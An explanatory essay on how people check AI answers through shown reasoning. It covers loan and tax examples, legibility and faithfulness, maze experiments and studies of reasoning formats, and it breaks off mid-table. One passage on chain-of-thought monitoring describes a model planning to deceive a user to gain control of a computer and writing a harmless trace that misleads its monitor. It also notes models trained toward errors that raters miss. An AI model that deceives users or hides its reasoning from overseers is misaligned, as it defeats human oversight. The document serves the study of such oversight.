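# Legible AI reasoning and the reviewer's expertise in checking AI outputs

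## What checking an AI's answer involves

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write out intermediate text before they give a final answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Developers train models to produce it mainly because it improves the answers. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on Claude, explains that a model with room to work can check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. As a side effect, the reviewer, who must decide whether to accept the answer, may be able to read this text too. A reviewer may be the user who asked the question or a rater paid by an AI company to judge outputs. How much the text helps depends partly on the text itself and partly on what the reviewer already knows about the subject.

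### A loan payment with and without its steps

Take a borrower who asks a model for the monthly payment on a loan of $20,000 over five years at 6% annual interest. The model answers $433.33 and gives no working. One thing the reviewer can do is redo the calculation. The standard formula for a loan with equal instalments is

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)),

where P is the sum borrowed, r the monthly interest rate (here 0.005) and n the number of payments (here 60). It gives $386.66, so the model's answer is wrong. This check is decisive, but it costs as much as solving the problem from scratch, and someone who can do that had little need of the model.

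Testing the answer against things the reviewer already knows takes less work. Repaying $20,000 without interest would take $333.33 a month, so any lower figure must be wrong. If the borrower owed interest on the whole $20,000 for all five years, the interest would come to $6,000 and the payment to $433.33. The balance actually falls each month, so the true payment must be less than that. The model's answer is exactly $433.33, and a reviewer who thinks of this upper limit will reject it. Tests like these can only rule answers out, though, and a wrong answer of $410 would pass both.

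Suppose instead that the model shows its steps. Interest is 20,000 × 0.06 × 5 = 6,000; the total to repay is 26,000; 26,000 divided by 60 is 433.33. The reviewer can check the steps one at a time. The mistake is in the first, which charges interest on the full sum for five years as though the borrower repaid nothing until the end. Naming the faulty step is called error localization. It requires more of the reviewer than noticing that the figure looks high, and it also identifies what to fix.

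However, every sum in those three lines is correct. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic but does not know how instalment loans work will find nothing wrong and may well become more confident. A drug dose calculated from a patient's weight can be wrong in the same way if the multiplication is correct but the dose per kilogram is for a different drug.

### What the reviewer gets to see

"The steps" can mean several kinds of text. A raw reasoning trace is what the model wrote while working toward the answer, including false starts. A summary is a shorter account of that trace, often written by another model. A justification is an explanation addressed to the reader as part of the answer, and it may describe reasoning the model never used. "Shown reasoning" means whichever of these the reviewer sees.

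Google prints a summary and a justification for the same small problem, the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide to its models for business customers. The sample justification goes through three textbook methods in order, and each arrives at x = −2. The summary is more like a record of someone at work. It tries 1 and 4 as factors, drops them because they add up to 5, settles on 2 and 2, and later puts −2 back into the equation to see whether 4 − 8 + 4 makes zero. That substitution is the quickest check in either text, and the justification leaves it out. (It confirms that −2 is a solution. To see that there is no other, the reader still needs the factoring.)

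In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three best-known American developers, withheld the raw reasoning traces of their main models. Anthropic says that no setting for Claude returns the raw trace, and gives preventing misuse as a reason. Programmers can request a summary written by a different model, and on the newer Claude models the field is empty unless they do. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe much the same arrangement for GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary available on request. Google's Agent Studio, a console for trying out prompts, shows a panel of thoughts by default. Google Cloud calls the panel's contents the full thinking process in one place and a summary in another, so a reviewer cannot always tell from the label which one they are reading.

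The Chinese developer DeepSeek was more open. Its programming interface returns the chain-of-thought text with the answer, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists thinking as on by default. OpenAI also lets people read the raw trace of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to programmers what to do with it. OpenAI does not offer raw traces for the models it hosts.

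These settings are all for programmers, who then decide what their own users see. For the consumer Gemini app, Google chose to hide the long version. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, defended the choice by saying that very few people read the thoughts in the app. If he is right, most users were not checking the steps even when they could.

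A raw trace may also be incomplete. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its thinking in a form people cannot follow, which makes the model more capable and harder to oversee. Publishing such a model's full trace would still leave part of its reasoning hidden.

### Legibility, error verifiability and faithfulness

Shown reasoning can be good in some respects and poor in others, and researchers have separate words for them.

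Legibility is how well a given reader can follow the reasoning and spot an error in it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, compares it to the public's demand that a court explain its decision in a written opinion that others can examine. The study sets a demanding standard, that the reader should understand the text so fully that any error would come to light. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely, counting a reasoning trace as legible if a person can read along, even where the reasoning is muddled or mistaken. It separately scores "coverage", which is whether the trace contains all the steps the reader would need to reach the same answer.

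Error verifiability is the extent to which the reasoning shown helps a reviewer tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The term comes from Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026). *Justified or Just Convincing?* applies it only to text that the user sees. In this sense, a good justification exposes the error in a wrong answer and confirms a correct one.

Reasoning can be readable without helping a reader check the answer. OpenAI gives a sample summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward and the answer, Paris, as well known, then mentions the option of adding some charm about history and art before settling on a brief reply. It is easy to follow, but nearly the same paragraph could have preceded the answer Lyon, and a reader who did not know the capital of France could not have used it to spot the error.

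The difference between readable and checkable reasoning also affects how to interpret published legibility scores. Emmons and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade traces from five systems, including its own, on hard test questions. Average legibility was above 97% for each system. To check whether the grader had favoured itself, they repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash and got similar results. They graded only traces that had led to a correct answer, which made sense because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning is visible. The scores therefore don't measure whether a reader would notice when the same systems are wrong.

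Faithfulness is how closely the shown reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace can be faithful without being legible. DeepSeek-R1, one of the five systems, occasionally switched into Chinese while answering a question in another language, and such a trace might record the work exactly and still be useless to the person who asked. Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three properties to establish. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly, and Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a model's written reasoning can differ from its actual reasoning.

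### Judging an answer and judging the system behind it

For many purposes a reviewer can leave faithfulness aside. Consider another sample from Anthropic, in which the model has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The summary consists of three lines and a result:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147. By the same argument, it must divide 21. Since 21 divides 147, it also divides 462 and 1071, so the answer is 21. A reader can confirm this with three multiplications. The model might have recalled the answer from its training data and added the algorithm afterwards, and the lines shown are summaries written by a different model. Neither affects the result, because the lines contain everything that makes the argument valid. Referees in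 mathematics likewise check a proof without asking whether someone found it by luck or after months of failed attempts.

Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction. For them, an explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well. Legible output lets the reader verify the solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it", where the prover is the model that wrote the solution. Either can exist without the other, and they hold that correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

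The situation changes when the reviewer is checking the system rather than a single answer. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know what it will do on tasks that nobody has checked, and a sound argument is poor evidence about that if it played no part in producing the answer. Emmons and colleagues have this use in mind when they give the example of a trace in which a model plans to lie to a user so that the user will grant it full control of a computer. A monitor who reads the trace can stop this only if the plan is written there. If the model worked out the plan elsewhere and wrote down something harmless, even a clearly written trace will mislead the monitor.

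The two kinds of checking overlap more than the mathematical example suggests. Shown reasoning often includes not only arguments but also reports of what the model did, such as looking up the dosing guideline or running the tests and seeing them pass. A reviewer can open the guideline or rerun the tests, but one who does neither is relying on the model's account, so it matters a good deal whether that account is true. The more an answer depends on such reports, the more its reviewer needs to consider where the reasoning came from.

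### Four outcomes, and why accuracy hides two of them

A reviewer can accept or reject an answer, and the answer can be right or wrong, so a review has four possible outcomes. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance. Rejecting a right one often starts with a false alarm, which is a report of an error where the reasoning has none.

The share of correct verdicts, the obvious measure of a reviewer, can be badly misleading. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. A reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%. An imaginary second reviewer reads the steps, catches eight in ten wrong answers and wrongly rejects one in ten right answers. Over 100 answers, the two reviewers compare as follows.

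| | Accepts everything | Reads the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 8 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 89% |

If an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading is 90% accurate, while one who reads the answers and judges 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones correctly is only 89% accurate. Averaging each reviewer's accuracy on right answers with their accuracy on wrong answers corrects this, giving the first reviewer 50% and the second 85%. Zhu and colleagues base their balanced score on the same principle. Weighting the two rates equally is still a choice. For a drug dose, the two wrong answers the second reviewer accepted may matter far more than the nine right ones somebody had to work out again, and for a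 first draft of an email the reverse could be true.

Kirchner and colleagues borrow two terms from the theory of proof systems that fit the table well. Completeness requires that the helpful model produce correct solutions and that the checker accept them. Soundness requires that the checker reject every incorrect solution, including those from a model of the same type that is trying to fool it. A reviewer who accepts everything never rejects a correct solution but has no soundness. No human or model meets either condition perfectly outside formal mathematics, so in their experiments the researchers look for high acceptance of correct solutions and low acceptance of deceptive ones.

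These distinctions matter beyond the single answer because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they favoured more likely. A rater who accepts everything still scores 90% for accuracy, but gives right and wrong answers the same verdict, so the model cannot learn the difference from that rater.

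A rater who makes the same mistake every time does more harm. Suppose the model offers two answers to the borrower's question, $386.66 with a formula the rater cannot follow and $433.33 with three tidy lines of arithmetic. A rater who does not know how instalment loans work will probably prefer the second, and training then pushes the model towards calculating interest on money the borrower has already repaid. Over many questions, this favours wrong answers that raters fail to notice. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this effect in two small open models, whose wrong answers became harder to catch after training on preferences, though the study used language models in place of human raters.

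## How shown reasoning makes checking cheaper

### Finding an answer and confirming it

The schoolbook way to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is to divide it by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). This takes up to 23 divisions, because the first 22 primes all leave a remainder and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Someone given "83 × 97" needs only one multiplication to confirm it. Computer scientists call this kind of extra information a certificate. It lets someone confirm an answer with much less work than finding it, and the check is just as reliable if the person who supplied the certificate is careless or dishonest.

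Certificates often settle a question in only one direction. If a model gives 83 × 89 as a factorization of 8,053, the reader can multiply, get 7,387 and reject that pair, but 8,053 may still have other factors. A claim that 8,053 is prime is harder to confirm because there are no factors to show. A reader who knows only school arithmetic has to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89. Certificates for prime numbers exist, but using one takes some number theory, so whether a text works as a certificate depends partly on the reader.

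### What the steps contribute

Few of the answers people want from a language model can be checked with anything as compact as two factors. Written steps can still make them easier to check by splitting one large judgment into smaller ones, some of which need only a calculator. The steps also show the premises behind an answer. In the borrower's loan example, the mistaken interest charge was visible in the first line of working but not in the answer alone.

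A reviewer can also stop at the first step that fails. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each takes a minute to check, and a mistake is equally likely to be in any of them. A reviewer who recognises the mistake on reaching it will check five and a half steps on average, while a correct argument still takes the full ten minutes. If nine answers in ten are right, the average review takes 9.55 minutes, so stopping early saves little time unless the model is wrong much more often than that.

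### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule captures the reviewer's choice. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check finds the error, L the loss if the error slips through (beyond the cost of fixing it in time) and c the cost of the check.

Suppose a model prepares a tax calculation for a small firm and is wrong one time in ten. A check finds nine errors in ten, and an undetected error takes 200 minutes to sort out later. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 200 = 18 minutes. Reading the steps is worthwhile because it takes only 10 minutes, but redoing the calculation takes 60 minutes and is not. If the other figures stay the same, reading the steps is worthwhile once the model is wrong more than about 6% of the time, while redoing the work is worthwhile only if it is wrong more than a third of the time.

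If the model improves and p falls to 0.02, the same check is worth 3.6 minutes. A rational reviewer then stops reading, even though one answer in fifty is still wrong. If the loss from a wrong answer is 2,000 minutes, the check is worth 36 minutes, and the reviewer has reason to read again.

The value of d depends heavily on the reviewer. Someone who knows little about tax and would catch only three errors in ten spends 10 minutes reading to prevent an average loss of 6 minutes, even at the original error rate. The rule also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects one right answer in ten and spends an hour redoing it. At p = 0.1 this adds an average of 5.4 minutes per answer, and reading is still worthwhile. At p = 0.02 it adds nearly 6 minutes, more than the check saves, so reading would do harm even if it took no time.

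### Explanations that allow verification

Some explanations lower c much more than others do. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They look for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

They give the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, while Avery, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If the AI's explanations let Avery recognise every one of its right answers, Avery can accept those and work out the rest alone. Avery's accuracy then rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even an AI that is usually wrong can help if people can tell when it is right.

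Fok and Weld compare the favourable cases to NP-complete problems, for which every known method of finding a solution becomes impractically slow on large examples, while checking a proposed solution stays quick. Their everyday example is a maze. Finding the way out may mean trying many dead ends, but a person can check a highlighted path by following it and looking for walls. A quotation can also make an answer easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a source the reader trusts, the reader needs no further confirmation.

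The same highlighting fails with a film review. In their example, the AI labels a review positive and highlights the critic's opening praise for the special effects, but the critic ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may faithfully show what the AI based its label on, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check it. For predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default, no explanation can show whether the prediction is correct. Even if two borrowers submit identical applications, only one of them may repay.

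A certificate also has to match the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, showing a path to one of them isn't enough. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, but this seems optimistic because the reader would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. People and AI together outperformed either alone in all five tasks where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld could already see the experiments' results when they classified the tasks.

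Even when an explanation can be checked, an error in it doesn't prove the answer wrong, because an AI sometimes gives the right answer for a wrong reason. A reviewer who finds the error may reject a correct answer, and to avoid that mistake they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

### The maze experiments

The maze comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022). They ran five studies, with 731participants hired through the online platform Prolific, to test whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, much as the rule above assumes. The researchers chose mazes because solving them takes no specialist knowledge.

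Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of which was the true one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The mazes were 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). The researchers measured overreliance, defined here as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

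| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
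| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A positive difference means more overreliance in the condition named first. Differences are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes. It made no detectable difference in the easy ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers had kept only easy mazes that all six of their test solvers got right without help. The result for the medium mazes does not firmly establish "no effect", because most of its interval lies above zero.

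The written path gave the same information as the highlighted one, but as a list of moves ("left, up, right") that the reader had to trace onto the maze. People who received the written path relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who received no explanation. The same problem may arise with language models, whose reasoning mostly comes as text, although a list of turns is unusually tedious to check. This comparison is weaker than the first because the researchers recruited the written-path group later and did not randomly assign people to the two formats.

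In another version, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently reject an answer when its error is obvious enough, but a program that can colour the illegal part of the path has already found the error and could have withdrawn the suggestion.

The bonus for a correct maze corresponds to L in the decision rule. When it was 50 cents rather than one cent, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In the last study, the researchers measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between a medium maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and one with an explanation for fewer credits, and the researchers raised or lowered the second offer based on their choices. Participants valued an explanation that highlighted the path 18.6 credits, or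 about two cents, more than a written one.

These results support the idea that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to spend, but they come from near-ideal conditions. Every wrong answer had a visible flaw in its explanation, the stakes were small, and recognising a wall took no expertise. Vasconcelos and colleagues also disclose that they first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text, and stopped early because they saw no large effect. They concluded that even their hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy because many people skimmed for keywords. That may well be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

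### Where checking stays expensive

A maze has a true exit, but a prognosis is harder to confirm. If a model estimates that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years, the patient's survival or death would not prove the estimate right or wrong. The steps let a doctor check the inputs, such as the stage of the tumour, but not the judgment that turns them into 70%. Questions of taste have even less to confirm, because a reader can follow every reason for preferring one opening paragraph and still prefer another.

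A long explanation can also take more time to read than it saves. At 200 words a minute, a reviewer can read a 2,000-word explanation in ten minutes. A 20,000-word trace would take 100 minutes, longer than the hour it takes to redo the tax calculation. A summary is faster to read, but it may leave out the part that contains the error.

In other cases the steps are short but each needs its own research. A legal memo that rests on twelve court decisions may take five minutes to read, but if finding and reading each decision takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes three hours. If one citation is bad, a reviewer who looks up three at random has a one in four chance of finding it. With the earlier values for p and L, those 45 minutes of work are worth only 5.

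Time pressure has the same effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that someone had clinically validated the tool. In effect, they wanted one check of the system instead of a check on every answer.

### Splitting a review into small checks

Random checks can work better than in the legal example if each has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many such checks a reviewer needs before accepting an answer. They build on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who can make mistakes.

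Zhang and colleagues' main example is a conference schedule that a model has presented as free of conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The organiser then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, checking Lee's entries against the records exposes the clash whatever the model replies. With J requirements, one random draw has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a conflict in a bad schedule. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. The model's explanation of an entry may guide the next check but does not count as evidence.

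Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and h the chance that the person executes it correctly. In the worst case, every botched check lets the false claim through. The chance that a false claim survives n checks is then at most

[1 − h(1 − q)]ⁿ.

For a true claim, let a be the chance that the model gives an adequate reply. The claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least (a × h)ⁿ. Both expressions shrink as n grows, so more checks catch more false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always replies adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 67% chance of passing 20 checks.

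Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a claimed product of two 20 × 20 tables of numbers (matrices). The reviewer could multiply the tables in full with an arithmetic tool or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies each table by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. The researchers aimed for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. With the same total effort, five small checks gave bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%, which meet both targets, while four checks were too few and six were too many. Full multiplication gave 6.2% and 93.8%, missing the first target because a person who does one long task has more opportunity to slip.

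This advantage depends on how tiring the researchers assumed each task to be. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets. Sampling works badly in the schedule example. With 100 requirements and a 90% chance of executing each check correctly, the organiser would need 332 passed random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, so going through the list once would be far more sensible.

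Small checks can also miss errors in the parts they don't cover. Sampling only the arithmetic in the borrower's loan, for example, would miss the faulty premise. Judging steps in isolation is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

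Nobody has yet tested whether human reviewers can carry out the proposed checks reliably. Zhang and colleagues report only simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the fixed checks that the theory requires. In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the initially right answers and 15% of the initially wrong ones without any change of answer. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest this may be because the reviewing model lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood.

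## Which forms of shown reasoning help people find errors

The maze experiments showed the same path in two ways, and only the drawn version helped. A language model's reasoning can be presented in more ways. A developer can ask the model for a list of steps, a plan followed by its execution, or a chain of smaller questions, and can display any of these as text, as a diagram, or one step at a time. Several research groups have tested such formats on people, mostly with school arithmetic, and got conflicting results.

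### Six ways to write out a solution

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats. One adds only an instruction to think step by step. In plan-and-solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In least-to-most, it splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In buffer of thoughts, it fills in a general template drawn from earlier solutions. In self-consistency, it makes five attempts and reports how far they agree on the majority answer. For the sixth format, GPT-5 receives only the question.

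The problems were grade-school sums, logic puzzles and factual questions that required combining several passages. Of 140 candidates, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format. For nine of these, they made faulty versions, each with a single error, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Fifty people each saw all six versions of one problem, some sound and some faulty, and either named the faulty step, answered that there was no error or said they could not tell.

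| Format | Votes for most helpful (of 50) | Faulty step named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Bare question | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Buffer of thoughts | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

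In every format, readers noticed an error in 92% to 96% of the faulty traces, but how often they could locate it depended on the format. The middle column counts only readers who picked a step. When those who missed the error or could not decide are included, readers found the faulty step in 21 of 24 cases with plain steps and 12 of 24 with plan-and-solve.

A gap as wide as 21 of 22 against 12 of 21 would arise by chance about once in 250 comparisons. But six formats make fifteen pairs, and this gap is one of the widest among them, so it is weaker evidence than the same gap would be if only two formats had been compared. A difference in false alarms as large as two readers against five would arise by chance about four times in ten.

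The small number of different traces is a bigger worry. The study had only six faulty traces for plan-and-solve and six for plain steps, so one or two badly placed errors could account for much of the gap. A weak sign of this is that none of the 12 readers who found the faulty step in a plan-and-solve trace classified the error as the researchers had. Perhaps a mistaken quantity appeared in both the plan and its execution, so that readers could reasonably blame either, but the study does not test this.

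Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning supports checking better than the structured formats people prefer. The least-to-most results fit that conclusion poorly, because the format is highly structured and its readers named the faulty step almost as often as readers of plain steps did. The preference for structured formats is also slight, since plan-and-solve won by two votes. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, people chose plain steps most often, with 16 votes.

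The study has other limits. The traces averaged about four steps, so a reader could hold a whole solution in mind. The participants came from courses taught by the principal investigator, who recruited them in class. Anyone who had already seen an error-free version of a problem could compare the next version with it, which ordinary users cannot do. The random order spread this advantage evenly across the formats, but the advantage probably raised all the scores. For the factual questions, the researchers could insert clean errors into only two formats, least-to-most and buffer of thoughts, so those two had a different mix of errors from the rest.

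### The same steps in an interactive display

Whereas Lim and colleagues changed what the model wrote, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed how it was displayed. They randomly assigned 125 undergraduates at two American universities to one of four displays. The first was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and kept the problem and a short summary of its key numbers in view. One of these let the reader move through the text one step at a time, with the important quantities in colour. Another turned each step into a line of simplified computer code, and the last drew the solution as a diagram with arrows leading from the given numbers to the result.

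Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school word problems and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected. The solutions were four to seven steps long. There were nine kinds of errors, including wrong units, missing steps and invented facts.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
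| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers were more accurate on both measures with each interactive display than with ordinary text, and chance would not readily explain the differences. The three displays did not differ reliably from one another in correct verdicts, so the study gives little reason to prefer the diagram to coloured text. It also doesn't show which feature improved accuracy. The summary of key numbers alone might account for a good part of the gain, because a reader can compare each step with it instead of searching the problem again.

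No pair of displays differed reliably in time, and times varied far more between students than between displays. The time statistics need caution because Zhou and colleagues report the same test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is very unlikely to be correct for all three. The conclusions about accuracy rest on their separate comparisons between pairs of displays, and those results do differ across the three measures.

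Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions and tired the students. That is a fair reason, but with only one correct solution per student, the study provides almost no information about how often students rejected correct solutions. The figures for naming the faulty step suggest that the interactive displays did more than make students suspicious, since suspicion alone wouldn't lead them to the right step.

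### Steps that stand alone

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format designed to let readers check each step of an argument without remembering or rereading earlier ones. Each step states its goal, repeats the premises it needs and ends with a partial result. Clicking on a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. If the reader finds a mistake and describes it, the model keeps the steps before the mistake and rewrites the rest.

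Eighty people recruited online judged solutions to four grade-school problems. Thirty-seven people saw the solutions in the new format, and 43 saw them as ordinary step-by-step text. Two of the four solutions were wrong because of errors that the model, Llama 3.3 70B, had made itself.

People rated the self-contained steps higher than ordinary text, but they judged no more solutions correctly with them. On a seven-point scale, they gave the steps 5.83 for usefulness and 6.09 for ease of use, compared with 5.43 and 5.69 for ordinary text. Both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests. Readers of the steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for readers of ordinary text, a difference that could easily be chance. With groups this small, the data are consistent with anything from a benefit of about five percentage points from the steps to a loss of about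 17.

Fewer people caught at least one mistake with self-contained steps (13 of 37) than with ordinary text (24 of 43), and Schröppel could measure how well people corrected mistakes only for those who had caught one. Almost two thirds of the people given self-contained steps, the format designed for checking, accepted both wrong answers, or at least never recognised what was wrong with them. The difference between the formats also falls slightly short of the usual standard of significance.

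The likely drawback of repeating the premises is length. It made the model's output about three times as long, with an average of 1,089 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) instead of 345. Some of the increase was formatting code that readers never saw, but the reasoning itself was also longer. Each step became easier to check, but readers had more to read, and on short arithmetic problems they could probably remember the premises without help.

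### Marking suspect steps in long traces

Reasoning models often write far more than four or seven steps. Before building a tool for such traces, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues asked nine experienced users what made the traces hard to check (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026). Several said the traces were too long and repetitive, and others could not connect conclusions with premises once the model started revising its work.

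The tool, ReasonDiag, looks for errors before the reader does. It splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims against web search results. It translates inferences into formal logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws red lines from each to the later steps that depend on it.

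In one session, a mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace of a digit-by-digit calculation. She started at the final answer and followed the red lines back to a step where the model should have borrowed one from the thousands digit but had left that digit unchanged. In another session, a doctoral student in machine learning examined an answer about baseball statistics, which he did not know well. He noticed that the model had first labelled a figure as uncertain and later used it as an established fact.

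The automatic checks make many mistakes. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the tool found 80% of the erroneous sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. A simple prompt to GPT-5 found 66% of the erroneous sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false flags in order to catch more errors, so their tool flags any inference with an unstated assumption and any claim for which the sources conflict or are missing. If a 97-step trace had ten errors, these rates would produce about 26 flags, eight of them real. The reader would have 26 steps to check instead of 97, but would need to know enough to dismiss 18 false flags and would get no warning of the other two errors.

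Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating erroneous steps. The study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found. Schröppel's participants also rated a format highly without judging better, so these ratings are weak evidence of whether ReasonDiag improves checking.

### A score with four cells

A fair comparison of formats also needs a measure that gives reviewers no credit for simply accepting or rejecting every answer. Zhu and colleagues' balanced score, v_bal, meets that condition. It also accounts for how hard each answer is to judge without seeing any reasoning, which a plain average of a reviewer's results on right and wrong answers would not do.

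The calculation starts with a baseline verdict, for which a reviewer sees only the question and the answer. The verdict can be right or wrong, and so can the answer, which gives four groups, or cells. A reviewer then judges the same answers with the justification in view. For each cell, v is the share of these second verdicts that are correct, and the score is the plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

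False positives (FP) are wrong answers that the baseline reviewer accepted, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that the reviewer rejected. False negatives (FN) are right answers that the reviewer rejected, and true positives (TP) are right answers that the reviewer accepted. The table shows the score for someone who accepts everything, and the scores for solutions by Tulu 3.1, a small open model, before and after one stage of its training.

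| Cell | Answer | Baseline verdict | Accepts everything | Tulu, before preference training | Tulu, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
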